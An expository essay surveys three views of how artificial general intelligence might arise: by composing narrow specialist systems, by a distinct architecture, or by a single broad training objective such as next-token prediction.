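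Minsky thought that minds work in much the same way. In the *Prologue* to his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he says you can build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself". He called these parts agents, but each is about the size of a simple subroutine in a computer program, far simpler than what people now call AI agents. In a later section, *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he says that no magical trick makes us intelligent. Instead, people have a great many imperfect methods, and when one fails they can usually switch to another.

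Minsky thought that agents had to be joined in very special ways to produce intelligence. One of his mechanisms, the K-line, records which agents were active when the mind solved a problem and switches them on again when a similar problem comes up. He also named a principle after Papert, which Daily Papert's *Papert's Principle* reproduces. It holds that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come not simply from new skills but from new "administrative ways" to use what one already knows. So even on Minsky's view, adding narrow programs without improving their organisation would make little progress towards general intelligence.

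Singh observes that few people have tried to implement much of the theory, despite the book's popularity. The robot supports a modest version of it, since even stacking blocks turned out to need many methods, but stacking blocks is far from general intelligence.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, treats "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks. He thinks most such tasks use many mental modules at once. This would explain the *g* factor without assuming a single general ability. If two tasks use many of the same modules, people in whom those modules work well will tend to do well at both, even if the quality of each module varies independently.

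Hanson has debated this since 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They mainly argued about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, but the answer depends partly on what intelligence consists of. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson distinguishes a system's content, meaning its small modular features, from its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular ones. He thinks content matters far more. He uses the analogy of New York, where anyone can list faults in the roads, subways and pipes, but few people would move to a better-planned city built elsewhere.

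Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees seem to have mostly the same brain areas as humans, yet they can't do 90% of human work, just as dialling 90% of a phone number correctly doesn't reach the right person. He added that a billion squirrel brains could not compete with one human brain. He also cited Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running project to give a computer a huge amount of hand-coded knowledge, as mild evidence that knowledge alone isn't enough. Hanson answered that Cyc might not contain enough knowledge yet, and that chimpanzees might lack social instincts rather than the right architecture.

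The squirrels are a poor test of composition, because they all have the same abilities and can tell each other very little. The chimpanzees are a more serious problem, because if Yudkowsky is right about them, a machine could have nearly all the parts of a general intelligence and only a small fraction of its abilities. But the comparison doesn't show what is missing. It might be an architecture or a few more modules, such as those that let people learn from each other. Hanson could count those modules as content.

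The two men agreed that human brains contain specialised systems that work together, but Yudkowsky doubted that people could build such systems one at a time. He compared human-like ability in a single field, such as biology research, to an economy that can manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Anything with the means to produce one would have the means to produce the others. Deep Blue could excel at chess and nothing else only because it didn't play the way humans do. The dispute is therefore about whether people can develop the parts separately and connect them afterwards, as the composition view requires.

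### Drexler's services and the patchwork

The most detailed proposal for doing this is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Eric Drexler describes AI as a set of services, such as translation or image recognition. Complex services can consist of narrower ones, including some that coordinate the rest. AI research is also a collection of tasks, so AI can gradually take those over too, and developing new services will then be one of the services. Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In his slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that comprehensiveness in CAIS serves the same function as generality in AGI.

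Drexler's argument depends on the service of developing new services, which lets the collection of specialists grow. A fixed collection, however large, would have what Goertzel calls closed scope.

To explain how it would work, he compares the services to tiles covering a space in which every point is a task and similar tasks are close together. Broader services have bigger tiles. When a task arrives, the system sends it to the service whose tile it falls on. If the task falls into a gap, it goes to a slower service that uses more resources and trains a new specialist. If that fails too, it goes to an AI research service that can try new network designs, training methods and data.

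A neural network can help find the right service for a task by turning the task and each service into a vector, a long list of numbers. The system then picks a service whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the task's. A common measure of how closely two vectors align is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. Online shops were already matching customers to products this way in 2018. Drexler cites an algorithm that could search more than ten million vectors and find a hundred close to a given one in milliseconds, so the number of services need not be an obstacle.

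Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) are more concerned about what could happen without a plan. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they say they think AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of AI agents that can do together what none can do alone. Nobody would have designed the network as a whole, and people might not notice at first that it had become an AGI.

Tomašev and colleagues expect a patchwork mainly for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialists. A coordinating agent might distribute the work, or the agents might buy skills from each other. Some of the workers might be people hired for narrow tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still call such a system a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the machines set the objectives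 and coordinated the work.

### A worked example

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with the task of producing a financial report. Agent A, the coordinator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines everything into a summary.

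Suppose some of the filings are in Japanese, which Agent C can't read. Under Drexler's scheme, Agent A would look for a translation service and pass its output to Agent C. If there wasn't one, Agent A would have a development service train one. The network could then use this new specialist for other Japanese documents.

Errors can compound in long chains like this. Suppose a report takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and one failure ruins the report. The chance of a good report is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the coordinator also has to choose a specialist at each step, chooses the right one only 90% of the time, and always gets a useless result from the wrong one, each step succeeds 85.5% of the time and the whole report only about 21% of the time.

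The 60% figure would also apply to a single general system that worked through the same ten steps, so it isn't an objection to composition in particular. The fall from 60% to 21% comes from having to choose among specialists.

Error checking can recover much of this loss. Suppose a checker reviews each result, catches 80% of the failures and never rejects good work. Whenever it rejects a result, the system chooses a specialist again and redoes the work.

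| Arrangement | Chance of a good report |
|---|---|
| Ten steps at 95% each | 60% |
| The same, with the right specialist chosen 90% of the time | 21% |
| The same, with checking and one retry per step | 63% |
| The same, with checking and unlimited retries | 72% |

Retries can't raise the figure above 72%, because one failure in five gets past the checker. With a perfect checker, every report would eventually come out right. Checking after every step would take about 12 step attempts per good report on average, compared with about 48 for running all ten steps before checking and starting again after each failure.

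This assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If the coordinator sends Japanese filings to the wrong specialist every time, retrying doesn't help and the success rate stays at 21%. The checker is still useful, because the system can stop when it detects a failure instead of handing over a bad report. With the same 80% checker, the system would hand over a report only 29% of the time, but 72% of those reports would be good.

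These percentages are made up, and how well a real checker works depends heavily on the task. It is easy to check that a program runs or that a revenue figure matches the filing. Checking whether the summary gives a fair picture of the company takes much of the understanding needed to write a fair summary.

### Tasks that nobody has listed

One objection to composition is that nobody can list in advance all the tasks people do, so some tasks will always lack a specialist. Drexler can reply that nobody needs a complete list if the system can build specialists on demand.

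I think this reply mostly works for tasks that recur. Drexler accepts that filling a gap takes data and computation the first time, and this is worthwhile if there are a million Japanese filings to read. The reply works less well for a one-off problem, such as a kind of fraud nobody has seen before, because there may be no examples to train on. An accountant would try to reason it out from what they know about companies and people.

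Drexler does expect broadly capable systems to be able to learn from single examples. He also expects the development service to delegate its own work to narrower services, such as one that recommends network designs. But a service that could produce a competent specialist for almost any new task, from very few examples, would already satisfy Wang and Goertzel's definition of AGI, which is about what a system could learn and not what it can do now. It wouldn't matter much that its components were narrow. So the reply changes the original view. On the revised view, the existing specialists don't add up to general intelligence by themselves, and most of the generality comes from whatever makes new ones.

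### Whether the coordinator has to be general

A similar problem arises for the coordinator. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson defends Drexler and quotes a critic who says that many complex tasks don't easily split into separate subtasks, and that combining modules to do well at new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. If so, the coordinator would need the general intelligence that composition was supposed to explain.

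Simple routing doesn't seem to require much understanding. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with a broken arm to the right department without knowing how to set the bone. Drexler's vectors and Minsky's K-lines both choose a specialist by similarity to past cases, which doesn't require much understanding either. But if a patient's symptoms come from two drugs prescribed by different departments, somebody has to work out what the problem is before routing it, and similarity to past cases may point to the wrong department. Splitting up an unfamiliar problem is often a large part of solving it.

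Perhaps no central coordinator is necessary. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could find each other and trade skills directly, much as firms do. Markets coordinate much specialised work without anyone understanding all of it, but firms consist of people, who are general intelligences, and a buyer still has to know what to ask for. Hanson himself notes that firms tend to keep work in-house when it needs tight coordination or when it is hard to write a useful contract for it. He takes the literature on this to show that most firms won't become huge, but it also suggests which tasks would be hardest to split among separate AI services.

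Another critic, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, expected Drexler's services to arrive before AGI, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought a single AGI agent would do better at most tasks once someone could build one. His evidence was that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end, as a single whole, had beaten systems that people had divided into parts. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems of much wider scope will need more.

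Developments since 2019 support Shah's view on this point more than Drexler's. Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. One large language model now does many jobs that he would have expected separate services to do.

A defender of composition can say that the division of labour now happens inside the model. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few small networks, or "experts", from a pool of thousands. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of the text, although nobody had assigned them specialities. This is good evidence for Minsky's idea that capable systems contain specialised parts. But the developers trained the managing component and the experts together, so it is not evidence that people can build specialists separately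 and connect them later.

### Whether separately built parts fit together

Ronald Brachman raised this problem in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (Brachman, 2006). He warned that the field had broken up into specialties whose researchers took little interest in each other's work. He agreed with Minsky that intelligent behaviour can come from components that are not intelligent in isolation. But he thought this depended on how the components interact, and a field that studied each one separately had no place for studying their interactions. He therefore did not think that intelligent behaviour would emerge by itself as the separate specialties improved.

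Some mismatches are mundane, like incompatible programming languages. The harder ones arise between components that need to influence each other constantly. If a vision program outputs a list of objects and a planning program accepts one, their formats match, but passing the list may not be enough. When the planner needs a cup that is partly hidden behind a box, the vision program should look for part of a cup, so it needs information from the planner before it finishes the list. The block-building robot had this problem when it needed knowledge about likely objects in order to see.

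Hanson answers that standards develop once there is money to be made from them. The first car makers built whatever they liked, and suppliers, filling stations and repair shops later grew up around shared designs. Tomašev and colleagues likewise point to the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, which standardise how AI agents connect to tools and to each other. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. He argued that if two AIs see an apple for the first time and each builds its own concepts around it, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, and even shared source code won't translate between them.

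AI agents have got round much of this by exchanging ordinary text. One agent can write "find the revenue figures for the last five years and flag anything odd" and another can act on it, although neither has access to the other's internal representations. This is a success for the composition view, but it also complicates that view, because a program that can follow almost any instruction in English is not very narrow. The agents work together so easily because each already has this broad ability, which Minsky's agents and most of Drexler's 2019 examples lacked.

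### Are the parts narrow?

The clearest tests of this view are systems that engineers assembled from specialised parts. In *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) describe attempts by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to build such systems. Early attempts failed, but projects in the 2000s led to the first self-driving cars and to Apple's Siri. Brachman and colleagues call these quantum leaps and say that integrating sophisticated capabilities "in a fundamental way" is the key to general intelligence.

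They are good evidence that integration produces abilities the parts don't have. But Siri is one of IBM's examples of *narrow* AI, and the Stanford car that won DARPA's race is one of Goertzel's. In both cases, combining the parts produced a wider system that was still nowhere near general. Supporters can reply that there were too few parts, as Hanson did about Cyc, although it is hard to see what would refute this.

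The multi-agent systems of 2026 have a much wider range, but most of them do not test whether specialised systems add up to general intelligence. A "team of AI agents" now usually means several copies of one large language model, or of a few, with different instructions and tools. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents in a patchwork may be copies of a single base model, and count this as an advantage because it makes them less likely to work against each other. Their hypothesis only requires that each agent falls short of AGI, and an agent well short of AGI can still be far more general than AlphaFold.

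Singh warns against thinking of Minsky's societies as very much like human communities, because individual people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialised. A team of language-model agents is more like a human community.

In the financial report example, Tomašev and colleagues say that the network has an ability, financial analysis, that none of its members has. But if Agents A to D are all the same language model, each may lack only the others' tools. One copy with the search engine, the document parser and the means to run code might write the report alone. A team could still do better because it has more workers, which can work in parallel, check each other and share out more material than one copy can keep in view.

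Researchers could separate these effects by comparing three arrangements on the same unfamiliar tasks, with the same total computing budget: a team of copies, a single copy with all the tools, and a set of narrow programs under a simple router like Drexler's. If the narrow programs did as well as the other two, that would be strong evidence for the composition view. If they did as well only when a language model replaced the router, most of the generality would probably come from the language model.

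## The view that general intelligence needs its own design

Some people think that general intelligence needs its own design, which nobody will reach by improving narrow systems. They therefore conclude that most new specialised systems bring AGI no closer, whereas on the composition view every one brings it a little closer.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher behind Fjelland's argument about tacit knowledge, made an early case for this view in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He found that research on game playing, problem solving and translation had all begun with quick success and then run into unexpected trouble. Translation was the worst case. In 1954 a researcher built a mechanical dictionary, which replaced words in one language with words in another. Over the next ten years five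 government agencies spent about $16 million on automatic translation, but good translations still seemed a long way off. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had solved many of the problems early on, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Climbing does bring the man closer to the moon, but no tree is tall enough to reach it, and getting better at climbing won't teach him how to build a rocket. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel.

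The analogy doesn't show whether AI researchers are in the climber's position. Dreyfus argued that they were, because he thought intelligent activity falls into separate areas. Computers did well at simple associations, such as looking up a word, and at formal problems small enough to calculate, such as noughts and crosses. They did badly at formal problems too large to calculate, such as chess, and at everyday activities without exact rules, such as understanding a language. For these last two, he thought, people rely on abilities that digital computers lack. A chess player, for example, notices an undefended rook because of the whole position around it, without checking every piece in turn.

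Dreyfus was wrong to conclude that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. They now translate well and play chess better than any human. But translation improved because researchers replaced hand-written rules with neural networks that learn from examples, not because they built bigger mechanical dictionaries. Dreyfus had allowed for something like this change of approach. He pointed out that people did eventually turn lead into gold, but only after they had abandoned alchemy for chemistry and then nuclear physics. His mistake was to think that the new approach would need a different kind of machine.

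The fallacy is therefore a mistake about evidence, because an improvement doesn't show whether the same path leads to AGI or stops short of it. Anyone who thinks the path stops short has to say what the obstacle is.

### Mitchell on narrow and general intelligence

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the obstacle is common sense. Her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She notes that people had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as first steps toward much more general AI. She also quotes a later version of Dreyfus's analogy, in which a monkey climbs the tree. Dreyfus credited this version to his brother Stuart, an engineer.

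Mitchell's history of the field gives some reasons to take the obstacle seriously. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, programs that followed rules written by human specialists. These often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on tacit knowledge they never wrote down. Neural networks can fail similarly through shortcut learning. A network that has seen cows only in fields might learn to recognise grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Mitchell adds that some tests reward such shortcuts. By 2021 programs had outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", though they were still far from reading as well as people.

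This is a good reason to distrust a test score, but it doesn't rule out a continuum. A system with only a little common sense would also fail in many unfamiliar situations. Mitchell herself says researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would produce understanding or something more fundamental was missing.

GPT-3 is the hardest of her examples to dismiss. In an online comment on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021) agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data and tasks with very little. A program can play the video game StarCraft as often as it needs to, but most tasks in life can't be practiced that way. Still, he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples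 in the prompt without further training.

Few-shot learning matters here because a narrow system is one that people have to rework when the task changes. With GPT-3, they sometimes only had to type three or four examples. Nobody could get Deep Blue to play draughts that way. So Ngo's reply is strong for GPT-3, but it doesn't support the claims people made for Deep Blue.

A blog post from the same year, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, makes a similar point with numbers. It supposes that chess amounts to 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 to 1%, which makes GPT-3 a thousand times more general than a chess program and full general intelligence only a hundred times more general than GPT-3. But these figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends on comparing ratios. If we compare differences, GPT-3 is much closer to a chess program. Putting all three on one scale also assumes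 the continuum that Mitchell denies.

The review argues more convincingly that once researchers had solved chess, they could fairly easily apply the same techniques to other problems that involve searching through possible moves, and that this is how DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo to its successor MuZero. A method can therefore generalise even when the programs built with it do not. This gives some support to the people who called Deep Blue a first step, though the review agrees with Mitchell that the first-step fallacy is real and that people often overestimate how general an advance is.

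Mitchell could answer that the programs didn't carry the method from one game to the next. People did.

### How much of the intelligence belongs to the engineers

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who has long worked on AGI, bases his argument in *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI* (Towards Data Science) on the claim that narrow AI uses the designer's intelligence directly to solve a particular, well-defined problem. He thinks this is true even of systems that learn, because people still select and label the data, choose the type of network and adjust its settings for the job.

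The complaint is an old one. Dreyfus quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who wrote that no program of their time could work out for itself which features of an image to look for. Every program was therefore limited by "the ingenuity or arbitrariness of their programmers". (Dreyfus thought even this might be too optimistic. A program by Uhr and Vossler already generated and evaluated features of its own, and it still lacked the flexibility of human pattern recognition.)

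If Voss is right, a company that builds fifty narrow systems has mainly shown that its engineers can master fifty tasks. Someone who counts those systems as progress toward AGI is crediting the machines with an ability to learn that belongs to the engineers.

Voss also argues that narrow designs lack things an AGI needs, such as long-term memory and the ability to learn from a single example as it works, and that engineers can't simply add these later. He expects commercial pressure to keep most developers on narrow problems. A program built only for Go will beat an equally powerful general system at Go, so a customer who wants a Go player will buy the narrow program.

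Language models have weakened much of this argument. They first train on ordinary text that nobody has labelled for a particular task, and one model then serves a huge number of uses. Companies have also found that customers will pay for generality. Musser writes in a September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Memory can be bolted on, as when an agent keeps notes in a file, although this is cruder than what Voss had in mind.

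His main point is still useful for measuring progress. We can measure how much human work it takes to add one more task to a system, instead of how many tasks the system can do. Adding a task to Deep Blue would have taken something like a new engineering project. Adding one to a language model takes anything from one sentence of instructions to a new round of training, depending on the task.

### Nilsson's proposal and the core AGI hypothesis

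Nils Nilsson reached a similar conclusion on practical grounds. In *Human Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, which Goertzel quotes, he says real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the work people do for pay. Because there are thousands of jobs, Nilsson proposed building general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn or be taught to do any of them, rather than writing a special-purpose program for each. These systems would start with minimal, though still extensive, built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning.

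This is compatible with Nilsson's 1995 prediction that general programs would use specialised ones as tools. An accountant uses spreadsheets, but collecting more spreadsheets is unlikely to produce an accountant. Nilsson wanted researchers to work on the general program's ability to learn a job.

Language models meet some of this description. They are general-purpose, and a user can teach them a procedure by explaining it. But unlike an apprentice, who remembers the lesson the next day, a model usually loses it when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it or trains the model again. Goertzel concedes that by a practical standard like Nilsson's, a language model that was somewhat better grounded in reality and had the right connections to the outside world could come quite close to human-capable AGI. Nilsson's argument is therefore a case against building a separate system for each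 job, and it leaves open whether language models are the general learner he wanted.

In 2014 Goertzel gave the name "core AGI hypothesis" to the claim that building and studying systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building and studying narrower ones that generalise less well. He says most researchers around the AGI conferences have worked on some version of it. People who became enthusiastic about AGI after the recent successes of neural networks tend to expect that improving those networks will gradually lead to it.

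The hypothesis is about the work of creating and studying AI systems, so it doesn't require a sharp line between narrow and general ones. Generality could come in degrees, as Goertzel accepts, and still require a different design above a certain level. Altitude also comes in degrees, but a propeller needs air to push against, so no improvement to the propeller will take an aircraft into orbit.

Goertzel thinks so because the human mind has parts that language models lack. He uses a "standard model" of the mind, which researchers put together from work in AI and cognitive science. It has a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and for procedures, and modules for perception and movement. Roughly every 50 milliseconds, the memory for procedures selects one action, and the result changes the contents of working memory. Goertzel thinks much of human intelligence comes from how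 these parts interact. The language models of 2023 had a good working memory for text, but they had no lasting memory of events and no memory for procedures in the human sense. He concluded that improving them bit by bit would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing, though they might become components of a broader design.

The human mind is one design that works, but there may be others. Goertzel himself says that evolution adapted human intelligence to particular needs, such as keeping a body alive and raising children, and that artificial systems will mix generality and specialisation in their own ways. So if an artificial system lacks a component of the human mind, this matters only if the system lacks some ability as a result.

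The hypothesis is also hard to test because, as Goertzel admits, there is no precise border between a language model with a few additions and a new architecture that contains a language model. If an agent with memory, tools and a planner became an AGI, both sides could say they had been right.

### Closed scope and what would refute it

Goertzel's claim about closed scope is easier to test. He argued that language models can do only the sorts of task people have already demonstrated on the Internet. He accepted that the models of 2023 could be quite flexible within that range, and found that GPT-4 reasoned well about ethical dilemmas among aliens with unfamiliar customs. But a hundred years ago nobody had any idea how to do many of the tasks on today's Internet, and Goertzel thought that a model trained on everything written by 1923 would not have invented them, as people did.

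Refuting this would require a model to do something its training material contained no examples of, without people supplying the method. Researchers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it arrived at later discoveries. As a smaller test, Goertzel's colleague Alexey Potapov suggested giving a system basic information about spaceships and gravity, but no examples of a spacecraft using gravity to manoeuvre, and seeing whether it could work out how to do it. Potapov expected the models of the time to fail, because they combined features they had seen without understanding the concepts.

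It is hard to decide what counts as a new task. If proving theorems is a single task, even a highly original proof stays within a model's scope, but if every unsolved problem is a separate task, one new proof takes the model outside it. Goertzel's contrast with the last century favours the second reading, because much of what people have learned to do since then belongs to old activities such as mathematics and medicine.

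On that reading, AI systems have now moved beyond the closed scope. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, then formalised and verified it. The Internet could not have contained an example of the solution, because nobody had found one before.

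A weaker version of the claim, that models struggle in settings very unlike those they have trained on, is still defensible. Mathematics is a favourable case because it offers a vast number of worked proofs to learn from and a reliable way to check new ones. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, is evidence against even the weaker version, but the games are limited environments compared with a hospital or a building site.

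### The weaknesses Goertzel listed in 2023

Goertzel also listed specific weaknesses, and the clearest change since then has been in multi-step reasoning. He described a school competition problem in which GPT-4 chose a sound approach but then decided that the greatest common divisor of some number and 18 was 5, although 5 doesn't divide 18. On a set of university-level science problems, the best systems got no more than 36% right. He attributed this weakness to errors compounding over a long chain of steps. He found it intuitively clear that no variation on the transformer would reach the level of PhD research.

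In mathematics, AI systems have since passed that level. It is harder to tell whether they did so with a variation on the transformer, because OpenAI has published little about how Astra works. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, complains about this lack of information in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). Goertzel could still argue that the successful systems include something new, but not that the problem has remained unsolved.

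AI systems have also become better at building internal models of their surroundings. In 2023 the best examples came from tiny worlds, such as the Othello board that one network learned to represent from lists of moves. ChatGPT got fewer than half of the questions right on one test of spatial reasoning. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each new environment, including the positions of mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus, who had argued for such models for nearly a decade, called this vindicating. He added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and he expects the system to do best where it can check its answers.

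Developers have partly overcome the lack of autonomy. Goertzel called the agents of 2023 "extremely simplistic", and current ones can work through long assignments. But he also wanted a system's goals to grow out of its own history, as a person's do, and an agent that carries out assignments doesn't meet that condition. An AGI may not need to meet it, because a system that could do any job it was given would pass Nilsson's test even if it never chose a job for itself.

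The evidence on Goertzel's other complaints is weaker. Success at proofs and puzzle games can't show that developers have fixed hallucination, the tendency to make up plausible falsehoods, or models' limited theory of mind. Those tasks don't measure how often a model invents a legal case or misjudges what somebody believes. Mathematicians can use a proof checker to catch invented steps, but historians have no comparable tool. Goertzel also found the models' writing banal. When asked for a poem in the style of the Beat poets, GPT-4 produced tidy rhyming verses, and asking for something less clichéd made no difference.

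### Goertzel and Bach in September 2026

Goertzel still makes this last complaint. He told Musser that Astra still lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster and let him get more done.

The first part of this is weak evidence against AGI. Human-capable AGI, in Goertzel's sense, only has to match people, so it wouldn't have to do anything he can't. The evidence also comes from one person's experience with the work he happened to give the AI. His point about the missing creative spark matters more, because he thinks people use creativity to extend the range of what they can do. But a new proof of a famous problem is creative by most standards, so he would need to say what kind of creativity is still missing.

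Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a different objection. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole Internet, or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better.

Bach's standard is about how efficiently a system learns, so a system could do everything people can do and still fail it. The comparison with people also isn't quite fair, because some human learning happened in advance, through evolution. A child has read very little, but the human brain encodes "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", as the roboticist Hans Moravec put it in a passage Mitchell quotes.

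Learning efficiency still matters for tasks with few examples, as Ngo conceded to Mitchell. A new employee can pick up a firm's unwritten procedures by watching colleagues for a few weeks. A system that needs thousands of examples can't learn them that way, however much text about other firms it was trained on.

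## The view that one broad training task produces general ability

Language models fit neither of these views well. Their developers trained one network to predict the next piece of text, without connecting thousands of specialists or building in the separate memories and modules on Goertzel's list. The network turned out to be able to translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions about history. Some researchers conclude that one training task can produce general ability if doing it well takes enough different skills.

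### How predicting text rewards other skills

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and calculates the loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token. The loss measures, in bits, how badly the model predicted the text. A token adds nothing to the sum if its probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and about ten bits if it was 1/1,000. After each batch of text, the program changes the network's internal numbers slightly, in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

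The formula has no term for arithmetic, but suppose the training text contains this story: "Maria bought three boxes of six eggs. On the way home she dropped one box, and every egg in it broke. That left her with twelve good eggs." These made-up figures show the loss different models might have on the word "twelve".

| What the model has learned | Probability of "twelve" | Loss on that word |
|---|---|---|
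| Nothing (50,000 tokens, all equally likely) | 0.00002 | 15.6 bits |
| A number comes next (twenty numbers, all equally likely) | 0.05 | 4.3 bits |
| To multiply three by six, but not to allow for the accident | 0.02 | 5.6 bits |
| To multiply, then take away the broken eggs | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |

The third model does worse than the second because it has put most of its probability on "eighteen". A partial skill can make the prediction of a particular word worse than having no skill at all, although it helps in stories where nobody drops anything. To get from 4.3 bits to 0.15, a model must do some arithmetic and exclude broken eggs from the count of good ones.

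A network could memorise this one story, but the training text has countless others with different numbers, objects and accidents, and no network has room for them all. A procedure that works on every such story lowers the loss much more than memorised stories that take up the same space.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a strong version of this claim in 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. To predict what people write, for example, a model has to work out something about their thoughts and feelings. This goes a bit too far, because anything that improves prediction lowers the loss, including the shortcuts Mitchell described. Understanding would help a model predict, but the formula doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

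### Why small changes in the loss matter

Learning to handle the broken eggs lowers the loss on the word "twelve" by about four bits, but few words require that skill to predict. If one token in a million does, the average loss falls by only about four millionths of a bit.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* turns this into a theory by treating a model's ability as a collection of separate skills. It writes the expected loss as a sum over skills, weighted by how often the text requires each one. If every skill takes up the same capacity C, a network with N adjustable numbers can learn roughly N/C of them. Suppose also that the network learns the most commonly needed skills first, and that the need for further skills falls off as a power law. Then the part of the loss that further learning could remove shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where α is a constant. With an α of 0.1, a network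 ten times as large would still have 79% of that loss.

Small gains can still matter because rare skills can be valuable. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* points out that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem.

Sceptics can use the same fact. *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts, for the sake of argument, that more data and computing power would eventually turn a language model into an AGI. But we still wouldn't know how much more it would take. It might be ten times as much, or 10¹⁰⁰ times as much if the abilities that matter come only with the last tiny reduction in loss.

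A falling average loss is good evidence that a model is learning something, but weak evidence of which skills it is learning. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes a common method of forecasting test scores as too rigid. The method assumes that the average loss is enough to predict performance on every task, and that each score follows an S-shaped curve from chance to a ceiling.

### From prediction to agents

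The most likely text isn't always true, and a bigger network also won't fix this problem with prediction alone. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) compares two prompts. After "5 + 4 =", the best prediction is 9, so predicting well requires arithmetic. The second prompt is "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Even a model that had worked out the solution would predict badly by giving it, because people on the Internet write that nobody has solved alignment.

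Sutskever's answer to this kind of worry was to ask the model what a very insightful person would say. According to the essay, clever prompts probably have limited effect. If a prompt is presented as an excerpt from a 2050 alignment textbook, the most likely source of such text today is someone discussing prompts.

Developers therefore train the model further on examples of instructions followed by good responses. The model still predicts text, but now it predicts what a helpful answerer would write, so users no longer have to phrase a request as the beginning of a document. This stage adds little knowledge, since the imaginary answerer knows no more about unsolved problems than the people who wrote the examples.

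In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers rather than copying examples. Something scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the version used for ChatGPT, people judge a sample of answers, and the developers use these judgements to train a reward function, a second program that predicts what people will approve of. Sutskever explained to Patel that people train only the reward function, and the AI generates the data that then trains the model.

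For some problems, developers can judge answers more reliably, by using a proof checker to verify a proof or running tests to see whether a program works. Training can then reward a solution that nobody has written before. It also encourages the model to write out as much intermediate working as the problem requires, because only the result is scored. Sutskever said in 2023 that models were bad at multi-step reasoning mainly when they couldn't "think out loud".

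A model can learn from checkable problems only if it sometimes solves them. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will produce about three correct solutions in 64 attempts, and training can reinforce those. If a model succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, all 64 will almost certainly fail and it will learn nothing. Training on prediction first gives the model enough skill to solve some of the problems.

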